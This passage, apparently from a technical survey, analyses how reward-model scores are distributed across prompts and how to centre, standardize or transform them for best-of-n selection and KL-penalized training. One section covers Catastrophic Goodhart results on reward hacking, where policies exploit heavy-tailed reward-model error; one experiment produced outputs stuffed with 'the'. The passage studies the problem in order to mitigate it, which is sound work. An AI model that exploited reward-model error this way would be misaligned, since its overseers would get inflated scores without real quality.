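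The difference mattered in their search experiment, where an algorithm chose which beginning to complete many times. With 500 samples per problem, choosing by the fitted tail gave a total best score of 91.2 over the 30 problems, and choosing by the mean gave 61.5. The difference of about one score unit per problem is meaningful, but the ratio of the totals isn't, because each problem's offset adds the same amount to both.

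*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) avoids sampling by having ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary has about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including word fragments and pieces of computer code. On the tokens that all the models share, every model's scores had positive skew, ranging from 0.07 to 1.76. Two releases of one 27-billion-parameter Skywork model had skews of 0.88 and 0.07 and variances of 12.0 and 1.0, respectively. Because the prompt and the responses were identical, these differences must come from the reward models.

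Rounding can also affect a Q-Q plot. In their printed scores for one model, values near -9.4 are 1/16 apart, while values just below 4 are multiples of 1/64. The spacing between low-precision numbers widens away from zero, so a prompt with a large offset will have wider steps in its plot.

### Why the shapes differ

The studies conflict most clearly on the direction of the skew. ArmoRM's scores have a skew of +1.06 over the vocabulary in the single-token study, but in *AdaBoN* they have a negative skew on the vast majority of chat prompts when Qwen2.5-7B writes the responses. Because the reward model is the same, the difference must come from the prompts and responses. The upper tail is long in the single-token study because very few tokens are good answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. A competent chat model gives mostly good answers and a few failures, which produces a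 long lower tail. The policy matters even among ordinary language models, since ArmoRM's skews for the other three in *AdaBoN* were similar to those of the other two reward models.

The task probably explains most of the disagreement about peaks, since mathematics answers are either right or wrong while answers to chat requests vary by degrees. *Sample, Don't Search* suggests the Bradley-Terry objective as the cause, but that can't be the whole explanation, because developers also use it for chat prompts, where single-prompt scores often look smooth. Marking each response in the histogram as right or wrong would test whether correctness produces the peaks. If each peak contained a similar mix of right and wrong answers, correctness could not be the cause.

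Scores that form two clusters can still have a Gaussian upper tail. If the upper cluster holds most of the responses, nearly all of the top 20% comes from it. *Sample, Don't Search* points out that the wider cluster supplies most of the scores further out. Suppose 80% of scores come from a cluster with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and 20% from one with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The second cluster supplies most of the scores above 4.9, but a sample of 1,024 responses would contain only about 3 scores that high. The wider cluster may well be the wrong answers, since *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found that incorrect responses often have the larger score variance.

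Li and colleagues found Gaussian tails in 5,000 completions that all share their first 100 tokens, which is a narrower case than ordinary sampling from one prompt. Ordinary sampling also varies the beginning, so a prompt's scores are a mixture over beginnings, just as a pooled histogram is a mixture over prompts. If the spread of scores differs between beginnings, the prompt's scores could have a longer tail than those from any single beginning. A 1-billion-parameter model also solves few AIME problems, so the tail may consist mostly of wrong answers that the reward model happens to score highly.

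Sample size explains less of the disagreement. A few dozen responses may be too few to reveal a second peak, but the studies with a thousand or more per prompt still differ. Separating the remaining causes would require scoring responses from several policies on both chat and mathematics prompts, with the same reward models and thousands of responses per prompt.

### Heavy tails and KL divergence

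Scores $R$ have a heavy tail if $e^{sr}\,P(R>r)$ grows without limit as $r$ increases, for every $s>0$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al.) proves that heavy-tailed scores let a policy reach a very high average score with almost no KL divergence.

The construction picks a cutoff $t$ and raises the probability of scoring above it to $1/t$. This adds at least about 1 to the average score, because a fraction $1/t$ of responses now score more than $t$. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

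$$\frac{1}{t}\,\log\frac{1/t}{P(R>t)}.$$

The table gives the exact number of nats required for three kinds of tail. For the power law, the chance of exceeding $r$ is $r^{-3}$, and the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1.

| Cutoff | Responses above it | Power law | Exponential | Gaussian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 | 500 |

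If the tail of the scores follows a power law, the policy needs less KL divergence for the same gain in score as it relies on rarer and more extreme responses. If the extreme scores are due to error, the other 99.9% of responses are as good as before, and true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a light tail, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in score.

These results describe which policies exist. Kwa and colleagues note that training might not find the harmful ones, and that other policies also score highly under a KL penalty. They did produce the effect deliberately by training a 1-billion-parameter model on a reward with an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The proxy reward passed a billion while the responses filled with "the".

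They also prove a version for selection by threshold, which is closer to best-of-n. Suppose error and true reward are independent, and we keep only responses whose proxy score exceeds a cutoff. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, the average true reward of the kept responses returns to its starting value as the cutoff rises. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and true reward has no upper limit, the average grows without bound. Neither theorem covers an exactly exponential error.

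Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n up to $n = 65{,}536$, with a standard deviation of 2 for true reward and 1 for the error. With Gaussian error, true reward kept rising as $n$ increased. With lognormal or Student t errors, it peaked in most cases at an $n$ between about 100 and 1,000 and then declined, though in one case it peaked only at around 100,000. A heavy tail of that kind would make little difference to someone who uses best-of-16.

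The good outcome requires error to be independent of true reward, as a counterexample in the same paper shows. True reward is a standard Gaussian. The error is light-tailed and has mean zero at every level of true reward, but its standard deviation is 2 for responses with true reward between -1 and 1, and zero for all others. With a score cutoff of 6, about one response in 800 passes because of error, and only one in a billion passes because its true reward is high enough. As the cutoff rises, the average true reward of the responses that pass falls back to zero.

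### Measurements on released reward models

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues first had two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and Starling 7B-alpha, score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The OpenAssistant model's scores were approximately Gaussian. Starling's were slightly skewed towards high scores and had a longer tail than a Gaussian, with one outlier in the exponential Q-Q plot. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 in part of the range and fluctuated elsewhere. They call this result ambiguous, which seems fair, since even a Gaussian with mean zero gives an estimate of 0.21 from its top 5%.

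Random tokens are a poor stand-in for a language model's output, so the experiment also used 16,000 texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat, each up to 133 tokens long and starting with five random tokens. Starling's scores for these texts had a longer tail on the low side. The upper tail looked light in every plot. The Gaussian Q-Q plot was nearly straight, the exponential Q-Q plot bent downwards, and the Hill estimate never levelled off.

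Since sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the Llama model's average, and the Llama model would almost never produce it. A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the Llama model. Best-of-n can reach far higher scores with much less divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out better ones.

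A reward model with a limited input length has finitely many possible inputs, so it has a highest score and its scores cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues call scores heavy-tailed when a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well over the range they take.

### Pooled tail tests

The 16,000 generated texts are a pooled sample. Almost every text would have had its own random opening, so the data are closer to one response to each of 16,000 prompts than to many responses to one prompt. Pooling affects light-tailed and heavy-tailed results differently.

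Write $w_x$ for prompt $x$'s share of the pool. The pooled chance of exceeding $r$ is a weighted sum over prompts, so it is at least as large as any single term:

$$P_{\text{pool}}(R>r) \;\ge\; w_x\,P_x(R>r).$$

If prompt $x$ has a heavy tail, the right-hand side falls more slowly than any exponential, so the left-hand side must too. A pool with a truly light tail therefore can't contain a heavy-tailed prompt with positive weight. Offsets don't affect this argument, because a heavy tail shifted by a constant is still heavy.

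But a pooled sample can miss heavy tails that occur on only a few prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 has scores that follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, and the rest have standard Gaussian scores. A pool of 16,000 single responses would include about 16 from the heavy-tailed prompts, with an 88% chance that none of those 16 scores exceeds 5. The tails would look light in the plots, although best-of-n on one of those prompts would sample from a heavy tail every time. The pool also gives no information about prompts outside it, and text that begins with random tokens may not resemble what users ask.

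Differences between prompt means can make pooled scores look more Gaussian than the scores within each prompt, which makes a moderately long tail harder to see. If the scores within every prompt followed a Laplace distribution and the offsets were Gaussian, the pooled scores would look much closer to Gaussian over most of their range, although their upper tail would still be exponential far enough out.

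A pool that looks heavy-tailed is even weaker evidence about scores within one prompt, since unequal scales alone can produce high kurtosis. They also mislead the Hill estimator. For example, if scores are centred Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 on 90% of prompts and 3 on the other 10%, the estimate is 0.39 from the top 5% of the pool, 0.29 from the top 1% and 0.13 from the top 0.1%. The first value is close to the 0.41 of a Student t distribution, though no prompt has a heavy tail. The difference is clear only in the top 0.1%, which is 16 scores in a pool of 16,000.

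If the tails look light, the sample may still have missed a rare prompt that would change the result. Including more prompts of the kind the policy will face reduces this risk. If the tails look heavy, the next step is to draw several thousand new responses to each of the prompts that produced the highest scores. Reusing the original responses would exaggerate the tails, because their high scores helped select those prompts. If each prompt's own tail is light, the combined scores looked heavy-tailed because the prompts have different scales.

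### From light-tailed scores to light-tailed error

The theorems concern the tail of the error, but the plots show the tail of the score, which is true reward plus error. If true reward and error are independent, a light upper tail in the score implies a light upper tail in the error. This is because true reward is at or above its median at least half the time, whatever the error is, so extreme positive errors would produce extreme scores at least half as often as the errors occur.

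The inference can fail if the error and the true reward aren't independent, because a large positive error can cancel a very low true reward. For example, a coding assistant's responses might occasionally delete a user's files. If such a response has a true reward of -1,000 and the reward model gives it an unremarkable 2, the error is 1,002. The scores could be Gaussian even though the error had a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a light-tailed score can have heavy-tailed components, but call this unusual and don't expect it in practice. It seems more plausible when rare responses do great harm that the reward model can't detect.

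They also attribute the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured to dependence between error and quality. Gold reward would have kept rising if the error had been light-tailed and independent of quality, so if the reward models in that experiment were light-tailed too, their errors must have been related to quality. Proxy scores alone can't reveal this relationship, even with 10,000 per prompt. Checking for it requires a second measurement, such as human ratings or a gold model's scores, for many responses to the same prompt. Plotting the error against true reward would then show whether its spread is larger for mediocre or bad responses.

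## Choosing what to subtract and what to divide by

The Hill estimates in the previous section needed centred scores, and the Q-Q plots needed standardized ones. Other uses need other transformations. The table lists five common ones, roughly in order of how much they remove from the scores, and applies each to a response one standard deviation above its prompt's mean. $m_0$ is the pooled mean, which is 0 in the three-prompt example. The reference response is a stock reply that scores 0.5 on A, 0 on B and -2.5 on C.

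| Transformation | Formula | What it removes | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One global shift | $r - m_0$ | the model's overall level | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Centring on the prompt's mean | $r - \mu_x$ | offset and typical quality | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Centring on a reference response | $r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})$ | offset | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Full standardization | $(r-\mu_x)/\sigma_x$ | offset, typical quality and scale | 1 | 1 | 1 |
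| Quantile under the starting policy | $P(r(x,y') \le r(x,y))$ | everything except rank | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

All five keep the order of the responses to a given prompt, so best-of-n picks the same response whichever one we use. The choice matters when we use the size of a score, for example when pooling prompts, averaging gains or training on the transformed score.

### One shift for every prompt

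Subtracting the pooled mean shifts the whole histogram without changing its shape, so the prompt-dependent offsets remain. This is enough for setting one threshold on a pool of responses or for giving two reward models the same zero point.

Dividing by the pooled standard deviation as well gives them a common unit. In training with a KL penalty, this is equivalent to multiplying the penalty's coefficient by the standard deviation, so it changes how far the policy moves. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested two such global rescalings while training a 2-billion-parameter model. After one pass through the data, the model trained on raw scores had a length-adjusted win rate of 0.1% against its starting point. Standardizing with a running mean and standard deviation did no better, at 0.03%, but rescaling by the running minimum and maximum reached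 67%. Both are linear rescalings that treat all prompts alike, so the size of the rewards may explain the difference. Rescaling rewards to between 0 and 1 makes the KL penalty relatively stronger, and in the same setting a stronger penalty on raw scores also raised the win rate.

### Subtracting one number per prompt

Subtracting the prompt's mean score leaves the differences between its scores unchanged and still in log-odds, and it preserves the scale and shape of their distribution. It suits measuring how much selection raises the score, because that gain is a difference from the mean. It is a poor choice for ranking responses to different prompts if typical quality varies between prompts, since it lowered the quality of the selected data in most of the tests described earlier.

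Centring makes no difference to the ideal result of KL-penalized training. If $\beta$ is the penalty's coefficient, the best policy for a reward $r$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

An offset cancels here too, because the probabilities must sum to 1. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found that centring the scores alone made no difference in practice.

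Subtracting the score of a reference response also cancels the offset, but a score of zero then means "as good as the reference" instead of "average for this policy". This keeps information about how the policy's typical responses compare with the reference.

Subtracting the score of a reference reply works well if there is an obvious standard to meet. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. Scores are then comparable between prompts only to the extent that the reference is equally good for each prompt. A refusal is a good reply to a request for bomb-making instructions but a bad one to a request for a soup recipe, so replies to these two requests that score equally far above a refusal aren't necessarily equally good.

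### The log-sigmoid of a reference-centred score

Wang and colleagues go further and train on

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

They aim to sample from the starting policy, conditional on the response being "good". By Bayes' rule, that means weighting each response by its probability of being good, or by that probability raised to the power $1/\beta$ to control the strength. KL-penalized training on a reward $u$ weights each response by $e^{u/\beta}$, so the two match if $u$ is the logarithm of the probability of being good. If "good" means that a rater would prefer the response to the reference, the Bradley-Terry model gives that probability as the sigmoid above.

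Applying the log-sigmoid to the raw score, without first subtracting a reference, makes the result depend on the offset, which pairwise training does not determine. For example, if two responses to prompt A score 2 and 1, their transformed scores are -0.13 and -0.31, a gap of 0.19. Subtracting 3 from both raw scores widens the gap to 0.81, and adding 3 shrinks it to 0.01, so the strength of the training signal on each prompt would depend on an arbitrary constant. In the experiments, the uncentred log-sigmoid did worse than the raw score.

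The transform is nearly linear below the reference and flattens out above it.

| Score minus reference | -4 | -2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-sigmoid | -4.02 | -2.13 | -0.69 | -0.13 | -0.02 | -0.002 |

If one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, their raw scores differ by 2.3. With $\beta = 1$, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by 10, while training on the transformed scores multiplies them by 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell these responses apart, and a person might not care about the difference.

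The transformed score can't exceed zero, so its upper tail is bounded however heavy the raw score's tail is. This rules out the construction in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, which needs unbounded scores. The transform doesn't correct the reward model's errors, so a bad response wrongly scored 10 points above the reference still gets almost the highest possible reward, and best-of-n still selects it.

When several reward models are combined, the transform can change which response wins. Suppose one response beats the references for helpfulness and harmlessness 90% of the time each, while another does so 45% and 99% of the time. Summing the raw scores gives a tie, because the log-odds have the same total. Summing the log-sigmoids favours the first response. If the two judgements are independent, this sum is the log-probability that a response is good on both counts, and that probability is 1.8 times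 as high for the first response.

For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference to the 85th percentile of each prompt's scores under the starting policy. They estimated it by scoring 64 responses per prompt and training two models to predict a prompt's mean and standard deviation. If the scores are Gaussian, the 85th percentile is 1.04 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 2.02 for A, 1.04 for B and 0.57 for C. Estimating the percentile from the mean and standard deviation of 64 Gaussian scores has a standard error of about $0.16\sigma_x$, compared with $0.19\sigma_x$ for taking it directly from the sorted scores, but the Gaussian formula is biased when a prompt's scores are skewed.

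In tests by Wang and colleagues, policies trained on the transformed score had higher win rates than policies trained on the raw score at every level of KL divergence. Fu and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid policy did far better than the raw-score policy but won only 48% of length-adjusted comparisons against the starting model. The two results may not conflict, because Fu and colleagues used a single small KL coefficient, whereas Wang and colleagues varied the coefficient and compared policies at similar divergences.

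Fu and colleagues prefer the plain sigmoid, averaged over $M$ reference responses:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_i)\big).$$

This reward is the model's estimate of how often the response beats one from the starting policy. It is bounded both below and above, and it won 71% of the same comparisons. The benefit was smaller with GRPO than with methods that train a second network to predict rewards, so bounding the reward may help mainly by making that network easier to train.

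The average still depends on a prompt's scale. With many references, a response one standard deviation above the mean gets an average of about 0.62 on A, 0.70 on B and 0.78 on C. A larger scale makes the model more confident about which response is better. The added confidence is appropriate if the scale reflects real differences in quality, but misleading if it comes from rater consistency or training length.

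### Dividing by the prompt's standard deviation

Full standardization suits a pooled study of shape, because it removes differences in scale between prompts but keeps each prompt's skew, peaks and tails. It is also reasonable if there is evidence that these differences have little to do with quality.

The drawback of dividing by $\sigma_x$ is that a gap of 1 no longer corresponds to the same preference rate on every prompt. On prompt A it corresponds to 0.5 in log-odds, so raters prefer the higher-scoring response 62% of the time. On prompt C it corresponds to 2, so they prefer it 88% of the time. Converting a standardized gain back into a gain in score requires multiplying by each prompt's $\sigma_x$.

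### Replacing scores by their quantiles

The last transformation replaces each score with the fraction of the starting policy's responses that score no higher. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this the calibrated reward in *InfAlign*, where ties count as half. If ties are rare, calibrated rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 on every prompt, for any reward model and policy. Any strictly increasing transformation of a prompt's scores leaves its calibrated rewards unchanged, so they don't depend on offsets, scales or the choice between logistic and Gaussian noise.

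The word "calibrated" can mislead when it describes how a reward model's scores are distributed. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and plotted the scores against their ranks. They called the reward model miscalibrated because the points strayed from a straight line by amounts that varied with the prompt. A straight line would mean the scores were uniformly distributed, which pairwise training gives no reason to expect. The plot shows how much the score distributions differ between prompts, but it can't show whether the model's preference probabilities are accurate.

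Quantiles are the right scale when only rank matters, as with win rates judged by the same reward model. They don't work when the size of an improvement matters, because going from the median to the 84th percentile counts the same on prompt A as on prompt C. They also compress the upper tail, so the best of 100 responses and the best of 1,000 differ by only about 0.01. To reward very good responses more strongly, Balashankar and colleagues apply a further function to the quantile $q$, such as $e^{10q}$. The same function can be used for every prompt because the quantiles have the same distribution on each.

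Knowing the distribution of scores also helps in training. Calculating the exact probabilities of the best KL-penalized policy requires the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting policy's responses. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate that with standard Gaussian scores and $\beta = 0.1$, a reasonable estimate of this average would take about $10^{40}$ samples. With scores uniform between 0 and 1, the average is $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$ on every prompt, so no estimate is needed.

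#### Estimating quantiles from samples

To estimate the quantile, Balashankar and colleagues draw $K$ responses from the starting policy and count the fraction that the new response beats. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest error over all possible responses is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2K}}.$$

For the 100 samples used and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is 0.14. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 18,000 samples. The typical error at a single point is smaller, about 0.05 at the median and 0.01 at the 99th percentile, but 0.01 is also the entire distance from the 99th percentile to the top of the distribution.

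A small sample also loses the ranking among the highest-scoring responses. If we calibrate 1,000 new responses against 100 old ones, about ten of the new ones will score above every old one, and all of these will get a quantile of exactly 1. The quantile then can't be used to pick the best of the 1,000, so it is better to select on the raw score and use the quantile only to describe the result.

For training, a rough estimate can be enough. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. With one reference, the quantile shows only whether the response scored higher than that reference. More references improved the result when the training responses came from the starting policy. When they came from a stronger model, one to three references worked nearly as well as many, because most of the responses scored higher than the references.

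### Errors from a small reference sample

Means and standard deviations need estimating too. Suppose we draw $m$ reference responses to a prompt, separate from the responses we want to analyze, and subtract their average $\bar r_{\text{ref}}$. If both sets come from the same policy, a centred score has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(r - \bar r_{\text{ref}}\big) = \sigma_x^2 + \frac{\sigma_x^2}{m}.$$

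The second term is the error in the estimated mean. It is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't change their order or the shape of their distribution. When scores are pooled across prompts, it adds a new random offset for each prompt. Centring removes the original offsets, but differences between prompts still account for a fraction $1/(m+1)$ of the pooled variance, which is half with one reference and 11% with eight.

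Errors in estimating a prompt's mean score account for part of the selection loss from centring. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted the average of one, two or three other responses to the same prompt, the loss on HelpSteer shrank as they averaged more responses. Extrapolating to an exact mean still left a loss of 0.10 to 0.17 rating points, which averaging more responses would not remove.

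It also matters which model generates the reference responses. If it is stronger than the model being scored, subtracting the references' mean score also subtracts the stronger model's typical quality on each prompt. The weaker model's centred scores will then average below zero, by an amount that varies with the prompt.

#### The Student t distribution

Dividing by the standard deviation of the same references, $s_{\text{ref}}$, doesn't change the shape of a single prompt's scores, because both estimates are fixed for that prompt and the transformation is linear. But the errors in these estimates vary between prompts, since each prompt has its own references. When a prompt's eight references happen to lie close together, all its standardized scores are too large in magnitude, and when they happen to be widely spread, all are too small. Pooling the prompts therefore still mixes different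 scales, which dividing was meant to remove.

For Gaussian prompts the pooled result has a known form:

$$\frac{r - \bar r_{\text{ref}}}{s_{\text{ref}}} \;\sim\; \sqrt{1+\frac{1}{m}}\;\, t_{m-1}.$$

Here $t_{m-1}$ is a Student t variable with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. The numerator is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_x\sqrt{1+1/m}$ and the denominator is an independent estimate of $\sigma_x$, so $\sigma_x$ cancels from the ratio. Perfect standardization would give a variance of 1 and a kurtosis of 3.

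| References per prompt | Degrees of freedom | Pooled variance | Pooled kurtosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3 | 3.75 | infinite |
| 8 | 7 | 1.58 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 15 | 1.23 | 3.5 |
| 32 | 31 | 1.10 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 99 | 1.03 | 3.1 |

With eight references, 0.7% of the pooled scores lie more than 4 from zero, about 110 times the Gaussian rate. The tail is heavy in the strict sense, and in a large enough pool the Hill estimate would level off at 1/7. The scores for each prompt are exactly Gaussian, and the heavy tail comes from the division, but someone applying the results in *Catastrophic Goodhart* to this histogram would conclude that the reward model is dangerous to optimize.

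One way to avoid the mistake is to calculate the skew and kurtosis for each prompt separately and average them, since errors in the prompt's estimated mean and standard deviation affect neither. That takes many responses per prompt. With few references, one can instead compare the pooled scores with the scaled Student t distribution above, which they would follow if the scores within each prompt were Gaussian. If their upper tail is longer than that distribution's, the scores within prompts probably aren't Gaussian. The formula is only approximate for prompts with skewed scores, where the errors in the mean and standard deviation are correlated.

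These results require the references to be separate from the scores being standardized. Standardizing a response's score within a group that includes it, as GRPO does, limits how large the standardized score can be and changes its distribution.

### Shrinking noisy estimates

With only a few references, moving each prompt's estimate towards a value shared by all prompts can reduce the average error. For the mean, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, use

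$$(1-\lambda)\,\bar r_x + \lambda\,\bar r_{\text{all}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{v}{s+v},$$

where $\bar r_{\text{all}}$ is the average over all prompts, $v$ is the average of $\sigma_x^2/m$, and $s$ is the variance of the true prompt means. The weight on the common value grows when each mean is noisy or when prompts are alike. For a pool of prompts like A, B and C with two references each, $\lambda$ is 37%, and the mean squared error of the estimated means falls from 0.88 to 0.55. With eight references, $\lambda$ is 13% and the error only falls from 0.22 to 0.19.

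Zeng and colleagues designed this for training on problems with right and wrong answers, where a prompt's mean is the policy's success rate. Success rates are comparable across prompts, so it makes sense to use information from other prompts. In tests with four responses to each of 64 questions per step, the method made training updates less noisy than using each prompt's own mean. *EBPO* (2026) combines the two means in the same way for rewards of 0 and 1.

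Bradley-Terry scores are harder to handle because $s$ includes their arbitrary offsets. In the two-reference example, adding 10 to every score for prompt A lowers $\lambda$ from 37% to 2.5%, even though it changes no comparison between responses to the same prompt. Subtracting a shrunken mean also leaves a fraction $\lambda$ of each prompt's offset in the scores. Subtracting the prompt's own mean is therefore safer when results should not depend on the offsets, even if that mean is noisier.

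Shrinking the variance avoids this problem, since offsets don't affect $\sigma_x^2$. Geneticists face a similar task when they estimate the variability of thousands of genes from a few samples each. *Separate-channel analysis of two-channel microarrays* gives the usual formula:

$$\tilde s_x^2 = \frac{d_0 s_0^2 + d\,s_x^2}{d_0 + d}.$$

Here $d = m-1$, $s_0^2$ is the common value, and $d_0$ is the number of degrees of freedom assigned to it. Researchers estimate $s_0^2$ and $d_0$ from how much the variances differ across genes, or here across prompts. If the true variances follow the distribution that the method assumes, the pooled standardized scores have $d_0 + d$ degrees of freedom. With eight references and $d_0 = 4$, the kurtosis falls from 5 to 3.9.

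Shrinkage can overcorrect on an individual prompt. Suppose the eight references for prompt A have a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of the true 0.5, which happens less than 1% of the time. A response 1 point above their mean should have a standardized score of about 2, but it gets 5. With $s_0^2 = 1.75$ and $d_0 = 4$, the shrunken standard deviation is 0.81, which lowers the score to 1.2. This removes a false outlier but compresses prompt A's standardized scores too much. If true scales differ as much as they do between A and C, it is better to draw more references than to shrink heavily.

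### Prompts with almost no spread

On some prompts nearly all responses get the same score, for example when the policy always gives the same short answer. Dividing by the standard deviation then turns negligible differences into large ones. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that if seven of eight scores are equal and the eighth is one rounding step higher, standardizing puts the eighth at 2.47, however small the step is. The quantile has the same weakness, since it depends only on order. The sigmoid of a reference-centred score stays close to 0.5, because the differences remain small.

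A common precaution is to add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the standard deviation. Whether it helps depends on the units. With a rounding step of 1/64, an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 lowers the 2.47 to 0.88 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 lowers it to 0.13, but an $\epsilon$ of one millionth has almost no effect. Shrinking the variance has a similar effect, using a constant estimated from the data. *limma powers differential expression analyses for RNA-sequencing and microarray studies*, which describes widely used genetics software, reports that shrinking reduces the number of false positives from genes with very small variances. Dividing by one standard deviation for all prompts also keeps small differences small, but it doesn't correct for differences in scale between prompts.

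In a study of shape, it makes sense to leave out prompts whose spread is within a few rounding steps and to report how many there were. A prediction of the average gain in score should include them, in raw units, because selection gains almost nothing on those prompts. If a fifth of prompts have no spread and best-of-n gains 1.2 points on the others, the average gain is 0.96 points, and leaving out that fifth would overstate it by a quarter.

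## Predicting gains from best-of-n and from a KL penalty

Standardizing a prompt's scores doesn't change which response best-of-n picks or the KL divergence, which is $\log n - (n-1)/n$ when no scores tie. With ties, this formula is an upper bound, and the divergence is zero if all responses score the same. Standardization does change the units of each prompt's gain, and therefore each prompt's weight in the averaged curve.

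### The expected best of n scores

If one prompt's scores are Gaussian, the best of $n$ is on average $\sigma_x e_n$ above the prompt's mean, where $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. Averaged over prompts, the gain is

$$\text{gain}(n) = e_n\,\mathrm{E}_x[\sigma_x].$$

In the three-prompt example the standard deviations average 1.17. The last column of the table uses the pooled standard deviation of 1.80 instead.

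| $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | $e_n$ | Average gain | Gain predicted from the pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.20 | 1.86 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 2.06 | 3.18 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.93 | 4.52 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.78 | 5.84 |

The pool overstates the gain by 55% at every $n$. Most of the excess comes from differences between prompt means, and centring removes that part by lowering the pooled standard deviation to 1.32. But 1.32 is the root mean square of the $\sigma_x$, which exceeds their average whenever scales differ, so the centred pool still overstates the gain, predicting 2.34 at $n = 16$. Drawing 16 scores at random from the centred pool instead of assuming a Gaussian gives a worse prediction, 2.54, because the highest of the 16 comes from C about three times in four.

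With real reward models, the means alone can cause a large error. On HelpSteer2, 34% to 64% of the score variance is between prompts, so the pooled standard deviation is 1.2 to 1.7 times the root-mean-square standard deviation within prompts.

In raw units, C supplies 57% of the gain and A 14%. After standardization, all three prompts have the same curve, $e_n$, and each supplies a third. Multiplying a standardized gain of 1.77 by the average $\sigma_x$ converts it back into score units. Estimates of $\sigma_x$ from few responses are biased low, by about 20% with two Gaussian scores per prompt and 8% with four, so the average needs to be corrected for this bias.

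There is also a way to avoid assuming any shape. Given $N$ scored responses to a prompt, sorted from lowest to highest, the average of the best score over all possible subsets of size $n$ is

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\; r_{(i)}.$$

The fraction is the chance that the $i$-th lowest score is the highest in a random subset. Gao and colleagues used this estimator for their best-of-n curves. Replacing $r_{(i)}$ with the gold reward of the same response gives the gold curve. The estimate gets noisier as $n$ approaches $N$, and at $n = N$ it uses only one response.

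When score distributions differ in shape across prompts, multiplying the average standardized gain by the average $\sigma_x$ is no longer exact. If the prompts with the widest distributions also have the longest upper tails, the product underestimates the average gain. Averaging the raw gains across prompts avoids this error.

### Spending a KL budget across prompts

Under a KL penalty, scale affects the policy itself. Write $b$ for the inverse temperature, which is one over the penalty's coefficient, so that the ideal policy weights each response by $e^{b\,r(x,y)}$. Tilting a Gaussian this way shifts its mean by $b\sigma_x^2$ and leaves its variance alone. The KL divergence is the average of $b\,r$ under the new policy minus the logarithm of the average of $e^{b\,r}$ under the starting policy:

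$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = b(\mu_x + b\sigma_x^2) - \left(b\mu_x + \tfrac{1}{2}b^2\sigma_x^2\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}b^2\sigma_x^2.$$

The mean $\mu_x$ cancels, which removes the offset. The scale remains and determines how the policy's divergence is distributed across prompts. The table compares $b = 1$ on raw scores with $b = 1.32$ on standardized scores. Both settings give the same average divergence, and all gains are in raw score units.

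| Prompt | KL, raw | Gain, raw | KL, standardized | Gain, standardized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 | 1.32 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 0.875 | 2.65 |
| Average | 0.875 | 1.75 | 0.875 | 1.54 |

Training on raw scores puts 76% of the divergence into C and gives a higher average gain than training on standardized scores. The gain on a prompt is $\sigma_x\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, so a small increase in divergence adds $\sigma_x/\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ points per nat. After training on raw scores, this rate is 1 point per nat on every prompt, so moving divergence between prompts can't raise the average gain. After training on standardized scores, the rate is 0.38 on A and 1.51 on C, so moving divergence from A to C would raise it.

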